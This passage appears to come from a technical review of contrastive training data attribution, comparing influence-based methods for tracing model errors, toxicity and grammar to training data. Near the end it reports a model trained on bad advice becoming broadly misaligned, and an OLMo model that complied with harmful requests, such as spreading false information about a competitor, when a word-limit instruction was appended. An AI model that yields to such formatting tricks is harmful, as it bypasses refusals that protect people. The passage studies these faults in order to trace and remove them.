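Someone has to supply the reference and know that it is correct. Sindlinger and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the contrast outside test collections, which already contain the pairs. The work can be small, since Ladhak and colleagues corrected between five and twenty outputs per experiment. But when nobody knows the right answer, this contrast cannot be computed. Contrasts between sets of outputs don't need a correction, but they are less specific.

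The answer also depends on which reference the developer chooses. This can be seen in a related technique for explaining which words in a prompt led to an output. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", and the model continued with "barking". An ordinary gradient method usually assigns the most importance to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which mainly explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows.

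Yin and Neubig instead took the gradient of the model's output for "barking" minus its output for an alternative word, which they call the *foil*. The important word was "dog" when the foil was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking". Both results are right, because each explains why the model preferred "barking" to a different word. On twelve sets of BLiMP pairs, contrastive scores generally agreed better than ordinary scores with the words that determine the grammar, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, likewise describe their explanations of text classifiers as showing which label a feature is useful for, and against which alternative.

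For training data, the choice of reference can bring back the problem that the contrast was meant to solve. In the invented example, the corrected summary could instead read "A stunning strike from Lucy Bronze sent England through". This is as accurate as "England have reached the quarter-finals" but shares fewer words with the false summary. The clean match report still adds 0.50 to the log probability of the false summary, but it might add only 0.20 to that of the new reference. Its contrastive score would then rise from −0.05 to +0.30, and if the other scores stayed the same, it would move from last place to second. The score would now partly measure which examples taught the model to write "have reached the quarter-finals".

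This is why Ladhak and colleagues ask for the correct text closest to the erroneous output. Even then, one correction may fix several errors. In one of their examples, from a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the model placed a coffee shop in the city centre instead of by the river. The corrected text changes the location but also adds "English" before "coffee shop". Training examples that influence either detail will affect the score, and we can't tell from the score alone which detail was responsible.

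### Length and scaling

Differences in length also affect the score. Every additional token adds a negative term to a summed log probability, so sums favour the shorter text. Sindlinger and colleagues tested 100 pairs built on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. "I'm not playing anymore" is grammatical, but it is one word longer than "I'm playing anymore". Their smallest model gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in only 34% of pairs by total log probability, but in 81% by average log probability per token.

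Averaging does not remove the bias, because the average depends on how the model splits words into tokens. The model's tokeniser splits "only" into two tokens but keeps "even" as one. In an attribution score, the extra token adds a gradient that nothing in the other text cancels. Any training example that makes "not" more likely after "I'm" would change the score, regardless of its effect on "anymore". When the error is an omission, such as a restaurant description that leaves out "family-friendly", the reference has to be longer than the output, and short but accurate training descriptions may look like causes of the error.

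Scaling gradients can also undo the cancellation. Suppose the false summary has the gradient (3, 4) and the reference has the gradient (3, 0), where the first number represents football vocabulary. A training example about football has the gradient (1, 0). Its dot product with each output is 3, so its contrastive score is correctly zero. Scaling each output's gradient to length one before subtracting changes the dot products to 3/5 and 3/3, so the score becomes 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. If the reference had the longer gradient instead, the score would be positive, and a harmless football report would look like a cause of the false summary.

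Sindlinger and colleagues scale in this way, so their contrast removes shared effects only approximately. Dai and colleagues build the gap into the target first and then divide only by the size of the training gradient. This size is the same for both members of a pair, so shared effects still cancel.

### Examples that only lower the reference

In the invented example, the training example ranked second on the contrastive list has no effect on the false summary. It scores 0.20 only because it makes the correct summary less probable. An accurate article that refers to the England team only by its nickname might do this by training the model to avoid the word "England".

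Deleting the article would lower the odds of the false summary against the reference, from 2 to 1.64 if the false summary started out twice as probable. But the false summary would be exactly as probable as before, and the dataset would have lost an accurate article. A developer who wants the model to choose the right country may accept this, but one who wants to find false statements in the training data would be misled into examining an article that contains none.

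The contrastive score alone cannot distinguish these cases, since +0.20 could also come from an example that raises the false summary by 0.20 and leaves the reference unchanged. Keeping I(z, ŷ) and I(z, y) in separate columns solves this with almost no extra work. The developer can then rank by the difference and inspect or exclude examples whose production-only score is near zero or negative.

### Noise in the difference

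Both scores are estimates, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors. If A is the error in the estimated effect on log p(ŷ), and B is the error in the estimated effect on log p(y), then

**Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).**

If both errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The contrastive score is therefore less noisy than a single score only if ρ is above 0.5. With σ = 0.20, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.28 when ρ = 0, 0.20 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.09 when ρ = 0.9.

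In the invented example, the true contrastive scores of the corrupted summary and the clean report differ by 0.45. The following figures assume that errors are normally distributed and independent across training examples. If the errors for the two outputs are uncorrelated, noise puts the clean report above the corrupted summary about 13% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, this happens about once in 5,000 cases. The true production-only scores already put the clean report first, so a more precise estimate would only make that order more certain.

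Close pairs help keep the correlation high. Both scores use the same model, Hessian approximation and training gradient, so errors in any of these affect both scores. If the two output gradients are similar, the errors are also similar and mostly cancel. Less of the error cancels if the reference is reworded, or if the two scores come from separately trained models, since training is partly random. *TRAK* averages its scores over several models to reduce that randomness, and a contrastive measure can do the same if it subtracts the two scores within each model before averaging.

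Even with a high correlation, the signal can be weak, because when two outputs are nearly identical, the true difference in an example's effects on them may also be small. Ladhak and colleagues still describe influence estimates for individual examples as noisy and unstable. They therefore train a separate classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to judge the rest of the training set. The classifier can pick up patterns that many corrupted examples share, even where a single example's score is unreliable.

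## Experiments that score the same data with and without the contrast

Lam, Hasler and Hieber introduced the contrast to training data attribution in October 2022 with *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, which applied it to machine translation. Ladhak and colleagues introduced it for summaries and other generated text that December. Both papers rank the same training data with and without the contrast, which makes it possible to measure how much the contrast adds.

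### Contrastive Error Attribution on planted errors

For the test with planted names, Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base, a small pretrained language model, on the 204,000 news summaries for ten passes, saving a copy of the model after each pass. They ran Contrastive Error Attribution separately for each of the four swaps, using five false summaries and their corrections each time. Starting from an early saved copy, they took three small gradient steps towards the corrections and, separately, three towards the errors, then scored every training example by the difference in its loss. They used Electra, another small language model, as the classifier that produces the final ranking.

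The raw scores were very precise at the top of the list, but precision tended to fall when the list had to include more than half of the corrupted examples. The classifier mainly helps further down the list, where it can detect a shared pattern, such as a summary that names China paired with an article that names England.

The table gives the auPR of each method. BARTScore is a baseline that compares texts using a language model's internal representations.

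| Swap | Share of data | Random | BM25 | BARTScore | TracIn | Contrastive Error Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England to China | 1.17% | 1.2% | 31.7% | 9.0% | 5.7% | 94.1% |
| Wales to Scotland | 0.92% | 0.9% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 90.3% |
| Australia to France | 0.35% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 91.7% |
| London to Belfast | 0.61% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 96.4% |
| Mean | | 0.8% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 93.2% |

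TracIn did about four times as well as chance but, on average, much worse than simple word matching. Contrastive Error Attribution found nearly all the corrupted summaries with few false alarms.

The result held across a range of settings. Without the classifier, the auPR for London and Belfast stayed between 81% and 87% when the learning rate varied a hundredfold, and taking 20 steps instead of 3 lowered it by about two points. The choice of saved copy mattered somewhat more, with the auPR for England and China ranging from 77% to 86%. More corrected examples helped a little on the harder swap of Wales and Scotland, where the auPR rose from 68.6% with five examples to 72.3% with ten and then levelled off. The classifier helped much more on that swap, where the full method reached 90.3% with five examples.

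### Taking the contrast out

Unlike TracIn, Contrastive Error Attribution uses the contrast, replaces gradient products with actual gradient steps, and adds a classifier. To separate the effects of these changes, Ladhak and colleagues removed parts of the method and reran it on the swap of London and Belfast.

| Version | auPR | auROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.4% | 99.7% |
| Without the classifier | 86.5% | 99.0% |
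| Without the classifier or the contrast | 17.7% | 92.7% |
| TracIn | 2.1% | 68.9% |
| TracIn with the contrast and the classifier | 86.8% | 99.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in the contrast, and removing it lowers the auPR from 86.5% to 17.7%. The auROC still stays above 90%, which is possible because the corrupted examples are a small share of the data. The gradient steps alone raised the auPR from TracIn's 2.1% to 17.7%, but the contrast made the largest difference. The last row shows that the contrast also works with gradient products, although TracIn gained the classifier at the same time, so we can't tell from this row how much each contributed.

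This is strong evidence for the contrast, but it comes from one swap in a test that suits the method unusually well. The false and corrected summaries differ only in a name, and the planted examples all teach the model to make that substitution. The five errors are also in summaries of different articles, so any article-specific effects that the subtraction doesn't remove tend to average out.

### Retraining on real summaries and descriptions

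Ladhak and colleagues also tested the method on two datasets whose errors they had not planted. The first was a collection of New York Times articles with summaries. BART-large, a bigger version of the same model, learned from it to name people the article did not mention. One such summary began "Michael Mewshaw travel article on Naples, Italy". The correction left out his name.

They corrected 20 summaries in this way, removed the top-ranked training examples and trained again. They then used an automatic name finder to count summaries that named a person missing from the article. For comparison, they also removed every training example in which the name finder detected this problem, and called this the *oracle*. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's summaries match the wording of the human-written ones, and higher is better.

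| Examples selected by | Number removed | Summaries naming a missing person | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| Oracle | 23,000 | 7.14% | 44.94 |
| BM25 | 20,000 | 16.04% | 44.22 |
| BM25 | 50,000 | 14.81% | 43.67 |
| BARTScore | 20,000 | 15.00% | 44.28 |
| BARTScore | 50,000 | 14.27% | 43.11 |
| TracIn | 20,000 | 17.16% | 43.16 |
| TracIn | 50,000 | 17.86% | 41.16 |
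| Contrastive Error Attribution | 20,000 | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 50,000 | 5.24% | 42.51 |

Removing 20,000 examples chosen by Contrastive Error Attribution cut the error rate by about a third, twice as much as the best alternative. Removing 50,000 cut it more than the oracle did, but that was more than twice as many examples as the oracle removed, and ROUGE-L fell by two points, whereas it rose slightly with the oracle. Removing 50,000 examples chosen by TracIn lowered ROUGE-L by more than three points and left the error rate almost unchanged.

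A theatre review shows how the method could outperform the oracle. Peter Marks had reviewed *Snakebit*, but the original model's summary named Ben Brantley as the reviewer, and the summary from the model retrained on the oracle's data named Stephen Holden. After Contrastive Error Attribution, the model's summary read "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play Snakebit" and named no reviewer. The oracle relies on a name finder that misses some names in the training summaries, including the critics Joanne Starkey and Jon Pareles, so it leaves some faulty examples in the data.

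These missed names also affect the grading of the ranking, because some real errors flagged by Contrastive Error Attribution were counted as false alarms. Measured against the name finder's labels, the method had an auPR of 44.7%, compared with 22.0% for BARTScore and 17.8% for a random ranking.

The second dataset, E2E, pairs structured facts about restaurants with descriptions, many of which omit a fact or add one. Ladhak and colleagues corrected just five of the model's descriptions. For their oracle, they used rules that other researchers had written by hand after analysing hundreds of examples. Each method removed the same number of examples as the oracle.

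| Examples selected by | Semantic error rate | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6.08% | 53.42 |
| TracIn | 5.08% | 54.10 |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 2.76% | 54.19 |
| Oracle | 1.43% | 54.44 |

Here the two methods differed less in auPR than in the retraining results. The auPR was 71.6% for Contrastive Error Attribution and 65.8% for TracIn. A random ranking got 50.5%, which implies that the rules flagged about half of the training set. Removing the examples chosen by Contrastive Error Attribution lowered the error rate by 55%, compared with 16% for TracIn. Contrastive Error Attribution may have ranked the more damaging errors higher, but the experiment did not test this.

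Neither retraining experiment isolates the effect of the contrast, because Contrastive Error Attribution and TracIn still differ in all three ways. Ladhak and colleagues did not retrain a model on data filtered by a version of Contrastive Error Attribution without the contrast, and they report no retraining run after removing random examples. The classifier may matter more on these datasets than on the planted names. In the New York Times data, for example, it could learn to recognise summaries that open with a critic's name.

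The method also assumes that faulty training examples cause the errors. Ladhak and colleagues warn that the method may help less with clean, curated data. Errors may also arise because a model has learned a misleading pattern from accurate examples, and they say it is unclear whether removing data would help in that case.

### How close the reference has to be

Lam and colleagues isolated the contrast more cleanly and also varied the reference. They trained a German-to-English translation model after planting four kinds of error in its data, such as translating "August" as "January" and "Deutschland" as "Italy". They ranked the examples using TracIn with gradients scaled to length one. Roughly 12% to 50% of the examples in the subset they searched contained planted errors, a much higher share than in the summarisation test.

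The table shows the share of planted errors among the top 1% of each ranking, averaged over the four kinds. The first column uses the gradient for the whole model. The second uses only the source embeddings, which are the parameters that represent the German words.

| Target | Whole model | Source embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The false translation | 50.3% | 84.6% |
| The false translation minus an independent human translation | 58.4% | 93.0% |
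| The false translation minus its minimal correction | 98.7% | 100% |
| Only the wrong words in the false translation | 86.2% | 95.7% |

With the whole model, a minimal correction nearly doubled precision, while an independent translation improved it by only eight points. The independent translation was also correct, but it used different words, as did the reworded summary about Lucy Bronze.

The last row is a production-only measure that targets only the wrong words. It achieved most of the improvement without any subtraction, so much of the benefit of the contrast here came from ignoring the ordinary words. But Lam and colleagues used the correction to locate the wrong words, so this measure takes the same human effort as the contrast. The second column shows that choosing the right parameters can also produce part of the improvement.

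The size of the gain also depended on the model's design. Many translation models share parameters between the word embeddings and the output layer. With such a model, the minimal correction raised precision only from 50.2% to 69.1% when Lam and colleagues used the whole model's gradient.

The contrast made the ranking worse for one type of error, copying the input. Lam and colleagues added 176,004 German sentences to the training data, each paired with itself as the "translation", and the model began to copy its input. They took 40 of these copied outputs and searched 476,004 training examples for the cause. With the whole model's gradient, the production-only measure reached a precision of 99.4% in the top 10% of the ranking. Subtracting the gradient of a human translation lowered this to 94.9%. With the gradient of the source embeddings alone, the same subtraction lowered precision from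 93.0% to 70.8%.

In this case the entire output is wrong, so there are no correct words to weaken the signal. There is also no minimal correction, because every word has to change. Lam and colleagues suggest that the human translation is less useful here because it cannot provide a specific contrast.

### A rerun on larger models

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the planted-name test with three much larger chat models (LLaMA2, Qwen2 and Mistral), each with about 7 billion parameters. They used the same four swaps but only 1,000 examples per dataset.

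Contrastive Error Attribution had an auROC between 57% and 72%, far below the 97.8% to 99.7% that Ladhak and colleagues measured in the original test. BM25 scored between 69% and 78% and beat Contrastive Error Attribution in all twelve combinations of model and swap.

Wu and colleagues' own method reached 82% to 94%. It also uses a contrast, but it first subtracts the model's scores from before fine-tuning, and it averages over several saved copies of the model. On LLaMA2 with the swap of England and China, leaving out the subtraction lowered the auROC from 93.5% to 67.9%, and leaving out the averaging lowered it to 84.8%. The larger drop suggests that what the models had learned before fine-tuning obscured the effect of the planted examples. Wu and colleagues did not test their method without the contrast, so the contrast's contribution is unknown.

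The choice of reference may also have affected the result. Their description of the contrast suggests that the false and correct outputs came from different articles. If they used the same outputs when they reran Contrastive Error Attribution, the words specific to each article would not have cancelled. The larger models and smaller datasets are other possible reasons, and the experiment changed all of these at once. The result does at least show that the 93% from the original test doesn't automatically carry over to another model and dataset.

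### Tracing correct sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues asked which training sentences had taught a model a rule of grammar or a fact, and compared the rankings they got with and without the contrast. They trained the models from scratch on data they had not altered with false statements. The models follow the design of GPT-2 and learned from between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Those trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens have about 125 million parameters, and those trained on more have 356 million.

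To determine which sentences a good ranking should find, they first used a filter to select every sentence with the property in question, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They then trained one model on the whole collection and another on the collection without these sentences. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence of a pair, they concluded that it had learned this preference from the removed sentences, and used the pair to test the rankings.

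The table shows the four grammatical phenomena for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. *Negative polarity items* are words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question. An asterisk marks the ungrammatical sentence.

| Phenomenon | Example pair | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after filtering | Pairs used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / *There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 |
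| Wh-islands (question word separated from its noun) | Which girls ran? / *Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / *I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / *The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 |

Three gradient methods ranked a sample of five million training sentences: GradSim, a simple version of TracIn that uses only the final model; TrackStar; and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction to the curvature. For each pair, a training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. The outcome measure was how many of the top ten training sentences the filter had selected.

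| Phenomenon | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 | Did K-FAC need the contrast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below the best gradient method | Little difference |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | Level with the best gradient method | Little difference |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below the best gradient method | Yes |
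| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% | Yes |

The last column compares this ranking with one based on the correct sentence alone. For negative polarity items and reflexives, precision was substantially higher with the contrast, which Sindlinger and colleagues call essential. For the other two phenomena, the rankings performed about equally well. The researchers plot the comparison as curves and do not state the size of the gain.

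The facts came from a set of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. Only 52 facts passed the filtering test for the general text collection, and only 261 for a model trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best on these facts, but its precision in the top ten was only 35% and 26%. The contrast again made little difference. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that a wrong answer, such as Germany for the location of Paris, is one of many possible distractors, and no particular training sentences support it.

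BM25 only matches words. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so with the contrast BM25 simply searches for "himself". It scored 100% because the filter had also selected reflexives by their spelling. On facts, BM25 did substantially better without the contrast. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only "France", but a relevant sentence has to mention both Paris and France.

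The precision figures are approximate. There were only 33 pairs for negative polarity items, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, although influence scores can vary between training runs. The filters also make mistakes. In a check of 100 sentences, 62% of those the wh-island filter selected were correct, and it missed 38% of the real wh-islands.

The results also depend on the choice of test pairs. When Sindlinger and colleagues judged the models by average instead of total log probability, different pairs passed the filtering test. K-FAC's precision then rose from 30.3% to 46.2% for reflexives and fell from 50.9% to 27.5% for negative polarity items, where only eight pairs remained.

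### Influential sentences that the filter misses

A ranking can have low precision in this test without having failed, because many of the top-ranked sentences that the filter had not selected were still related to the rule. For negative polarity items, some of these sentences contained only a negation or only a polarity item. "The boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because "his" agrees with "boy" too.

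In work that appeared at about the same time, Dai and colleagues tested whether such sentences matter. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters. They always used the contrast, so their results do not show what it adds. Sentences that matched their filters made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. They set the matching sentences aside, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained again. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

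Both groups tested reflexives on the same set of sentence pairs, but they defined a match differently. Dai and colleagues required a relative clause inside the subject, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". Their filter therefore did not select "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which was among the most influential sentences in all five of their models. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter would count it as a match because it contains "themselves". The same ranking could have high or low precision depending on the filter.

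For facts, some of the misses point to a weakness in the method. On Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of gradients to length one, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

### Why the contrast helps more in some tests

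In the two main studies, Ladhak and colleagues trace errors, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues trace correct sentences. For the same pair of outputs, reversing one contrastive ranking gives the other. But a model usually learns a rule from many varied examples, while an error may come from a small group of similar ones, so a result about one kind of search may not hold for the other.

The most plausible explanation for the different results is that the property under study correlates with general similarity more closely in some experiments than in others. A production-only ranking favours training texts that resemble the output as a whole. Most sentences that resemble "Which girls ran?" are questions in which a noun follows the question word, so the ranking finds the right sentences without a contrast. But many sentences that resemble "I'm not playing anymore" contain no polarity item, and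 most articles that resemble a news story about London have accurate summaries. In these cases, a contrast is needed to separate the property from everything else in the text.

The translation results fit this explanation. With the whole model's gradient, the contrast nearly doubled precision when a single name was wrong and the reference was a minimal correction. It helped only a little when the reference used different words, and it lowered precision when the whole output was wrong. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not test why their phenomena differ, so applying the explanation to grammar is a conjecture.

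Other differences between the studies could matter just as much. Ladhak and colleagues combined five errors of the same kind and fine-tuned a pretrained model. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the data separately for each pair, which leaves more noise in the scores, and trained models from scratch. The studies also used different metrics. A high auPR for London and Belfast requires finding most of the 1,234 corrupted summaries, while precision in the top ten depends on only ten sentences. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

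## Contrasts that need no corrected output

A page of abuse has no minimal correction. A developer who wants to trace abuse, flattery or harmful advice can instead subtract the average of many harmless outputs, an earlier model's reply, or the model's usual answer to the same prompt. These references take much less human work than minimal corrections, but they differ from the undesired output in many more ways, and each extra difference can affect the ranking.

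### Toxic text against harmless text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) began by testing production-only influence. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on a billion tokens of web text. They first tried using the model's own toxic outputs as the target, but these were too rare and too similar to one another. Instead, they took prompts with toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts, a public test collection, and averaged the gradients of the continuations' log probabilities. They then scored the training examples with EK-FAC, deleted the highest-scoring ones and trained a new model from scratch.

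Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity (lower is better) rose by 21%, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Some of this damage may come simply from training on half as much text, since the paper reports no control that deleted data at random.

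The high-scoring documents often contained common tokens that had nothing to do with toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". This is the same dilution that Pan and colleagues measured in chatbots. To counter it, Coalson and colleagues subtract the average gradient of harmless continuations:

**score of z = −(ḡ_toxic − ḡ_harmless)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)**

Here ḡ_toxic and ḡ_harmless are the average gradients of the log probability over the two sets. The target quantity is therefore the average log probability of the toxic text minus that of the harmless text. The continuations don't have to be paired, so the sets can differ in size. In the paper, an automatic classifier, Detoxify, sorted the continuations into about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 harmless ones.

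*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) describes an earlier use of two opposing sets to find harmless-looking training examples that make a chatbot less safe. The method picks examples whose gradients are close to the average gradient for harmful examples and far from the average for safe ones.

Shared words cancel within a minimal pair, but across two unpaired sets they cancel only on average, which takes many examples. Suppose the amount of some irrelevant feature, such as sports vocabulary, has the same average in both sets but varies between outputs with standard deviation σ. With n outputs in each set, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), which is 0.63σ for five outputs per set and 0.02σ for 5,000. Ladhak and colleagues needed only five corrected outputs for each planted swap, whereas Coalson and colleagues found that 1,000 outputs, half of them toxic,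 were too few. With 10,000, the results were almost as good as with the full collection.

Adding examples does not remove systematic differences between the toxic and harmless sets. If 30% of the toxic continuations were about politics but only 10% of the harmless ones were, the subtraction would leave a political component, and a sober report on an election could score high. Sindlinger and colleagues warn more generally that a training example may score high because of a feature that merely co-occurs with the property under study. Slang and anger probably co-occur with toxicity, and length may too. The score uses the total log probability of each continuation, so if the toxic ones were five tokens longer on average, the gradients of about five ordinary tokens per continuation would remain after the subtraction.

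### A penalty in place of deletion

IF-Guide also changes the step after scoring. The loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so the document's score splits into one score per token. Coalson and colleagues mark the tokens with scores in the top 1%, plus one neighbouring token on each side. They start with documents that contain many top-scoring tokens and stop when they have marked 2% of the training data, or 20 million tokens.

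They keep these tokens in the training data but reverse the sign of their loss:

**L = −Σ log p(unmarked tokens) + λ Σ log p(marked tokens)**

With λ = 0, the model learns nothing from predicting the marked tokens, which is close to deleting them. With λ = 1, the default, training makes those tokens less probable in their contexts. Above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

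Coalson and colleagues measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations for each prompt, taking the highest Detoxify score among them (on a scale from 0 to 1), and averaging these maxima over all prompts. In four models trained from scratch, IF-Guide reduced this measure by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. For Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.557 to 0.101, while perplexity rose only from 25.8 to 26.8. Llama-3.2-1B lost more fluency, with perplexity rising from 17.8 to 23.0. Detoxify also sorted the outputs used as the target, which could favour the method, but toxicity also fell by more than half when measured with a second classifier trained to detect subtler toxicity.

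The full method combines several changes, and the tests on Pythia-410M give some idea of how much each contributes.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.571 | 20.8 |
| Detoxify removes toxic examples | 0.356 | 20.6 |
| Detoxify chooses what to penalise | 0.272 | 88.4 |
| Production-only scores choose what to penalise | 0.445 | 21.0 |
| IF-Guide without neighbouring tokens | 0.44 | 20.8 |
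| IF-Guide without the penalty | 0.301 | 20.8 |
| Full IF-Guide | 0.135 | 21.9 |

Dropping IF-Guide's penalty raised toxicity from 0.135 to 0.301. Even without it, IF-Guide did better than removing the examples that Detoxify flagged, so its choice of tokens has some value too.

None of these tests isolates the effect of subtracting harmless text. The version with production-only scores also lacks the document ranking and the neighbouring tokens. IF-Guide without neighbouring tokens still uses the subtraction, yet it did no better than production-only scores. On this evidence, the subtraction achieved little by itself. It may still matter in combination, because adding neighbours to badly chosen tokens would presumably not help. Only a run that removes the subtraction and keeps everything else could settle this. The number of neighbours also matters, since adding two on each side instead of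 one made toxicity slightly worse than adding none.

The method also does not seem to depend on finding one particular set of tokens. Coalson and colleagues repeated the scoring with four different models. Pairs of models agreed on only 45% of the tokens on average, but the resulting choices reduced toxicity by similar amounts.

### Several graded answers to one question

Having both kinds of output answer the same questions removes the difference in topic. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* for *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad data also behaves badly in other areas. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave harmful answers to questions about other subjects.

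A separate model graded ten sampled answers to each of 44 test questions on a scale from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Each answer's weight in the target gradient depends on how far its grade is from the average for that question. Suppose four answers get the grades 1, 2, 8 and 9. The average is 5, so their weights towards misalignment are +4, +3, −3 and −4. These weights add up to zero, so a component c that all four gradients share contributes (4 + 3 − 3 − 4)c = 0 in total.

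The topic of the question, the use of English and the habit of giving advice therefore largely cancel, without anyone writing a correction. Features that correlate with low grades among answers to the same question remain, so if bad answers tend to be shorter or more confident than good ones, the ranking will partly reflect length or confidence. A question whose answers all get the same grade contributes nothing to the ranking.

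The model trained on the full set of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential 20% of the training examples and retraining lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. All the examples gave bad advice, so the scores must have captured more than the difference between good and bad advice. Removing the 20% that Wildguard considered most harmful had no significant effect. Paulo and colleagues did not test a version without the centred grades, so the experiment supports the ranking as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the contrast.

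### An earlier model's reply as the reference

Some training data already comes in pairs. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each training example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, uses these pairs to trace a fault that nobody had deliberately introduced.

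The fault appeared in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo series. After DPO, the model still refused many plain harmful requests but complied when they came with a formatting instruction. For example, it never agreed to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests, including both versions of this one.

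Goodfire fed the replies of both versions through the earlier one and averaged its activations over each reply. It did the same with the accepted and rejected responses in the training data. This gives two kinds of vector:

- **behaviour vector** = activations for the later model's reply − activations for the earlier model's reply
- **datapoint vector** = activations for the accepted response − activations for the rejected response

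The researchers averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts and ranked 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity of their datapoint vectors to this average. A pair ranks high if its accepted response differs from its rejected one in the same way the new behaviour differs from the old. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an explicit or insulting request and the rejected response refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way round.

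Both subtractions compare responses to the same prompt, so much of the prompt's topic cancels, and averaging over 150 prompts reduces what remains. But refusals are usually short, apologetic and formulaic, while the compliant replies were often long and vivid, and the vectors contain all of these differences. When Goodfire compared ordinary conversations with training pairs in the same way, some of the resulting clusters reflected formatting changes or wordier greetings.

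A further test suggests that the averaged vector captured the fault. When the researchers added it to the earlier model's activations, that model began to comply with harmful requests, but only those that included a formatting instruction.

### Filtering the pairs and swapping their labels

Goodfire changed the training data in several ways, repeated DPO from the earlier model, and measured harmful responses to 120 prompts from real conversations.

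| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four models | 84% |

The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the data. The four models were among 20 that wrote the responses, and their accepted responses appeared unusually often near the top of a ranking. Removing the four models probably took out far more than that 8%. If all 20 had contributed equally, it would have affected more than a third of the pairs.

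Filtering the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably affect instruction following or school-level mathematics. Swapping their labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Both changes made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Swapping a pair's labels has a larger effect than deleting the pair because it trains the model in the opposite direction. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(βm), where σ is the S-shaped function that Dai and colleagues apply to their margins, β is a constant, and m is how much training has widened the gap in log probability between the accepted and rejected responses. At the start m is zero, so the pair pushes the parameters towards the accepted response with a strength of β/2. Swapping the labels replaces this push with an equal one in the opposite direction, which is initially twice the change made by deletion, which only removes the push. The penalty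 in IF-Guide works on the same principle.

Goodfire takes the 78% reduction as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. The highest-ranked examples support that interpretation, but the reduction alone does not, because reversing any pairs that encourage a behaviour should discourage it, whether or not the original labels were right.

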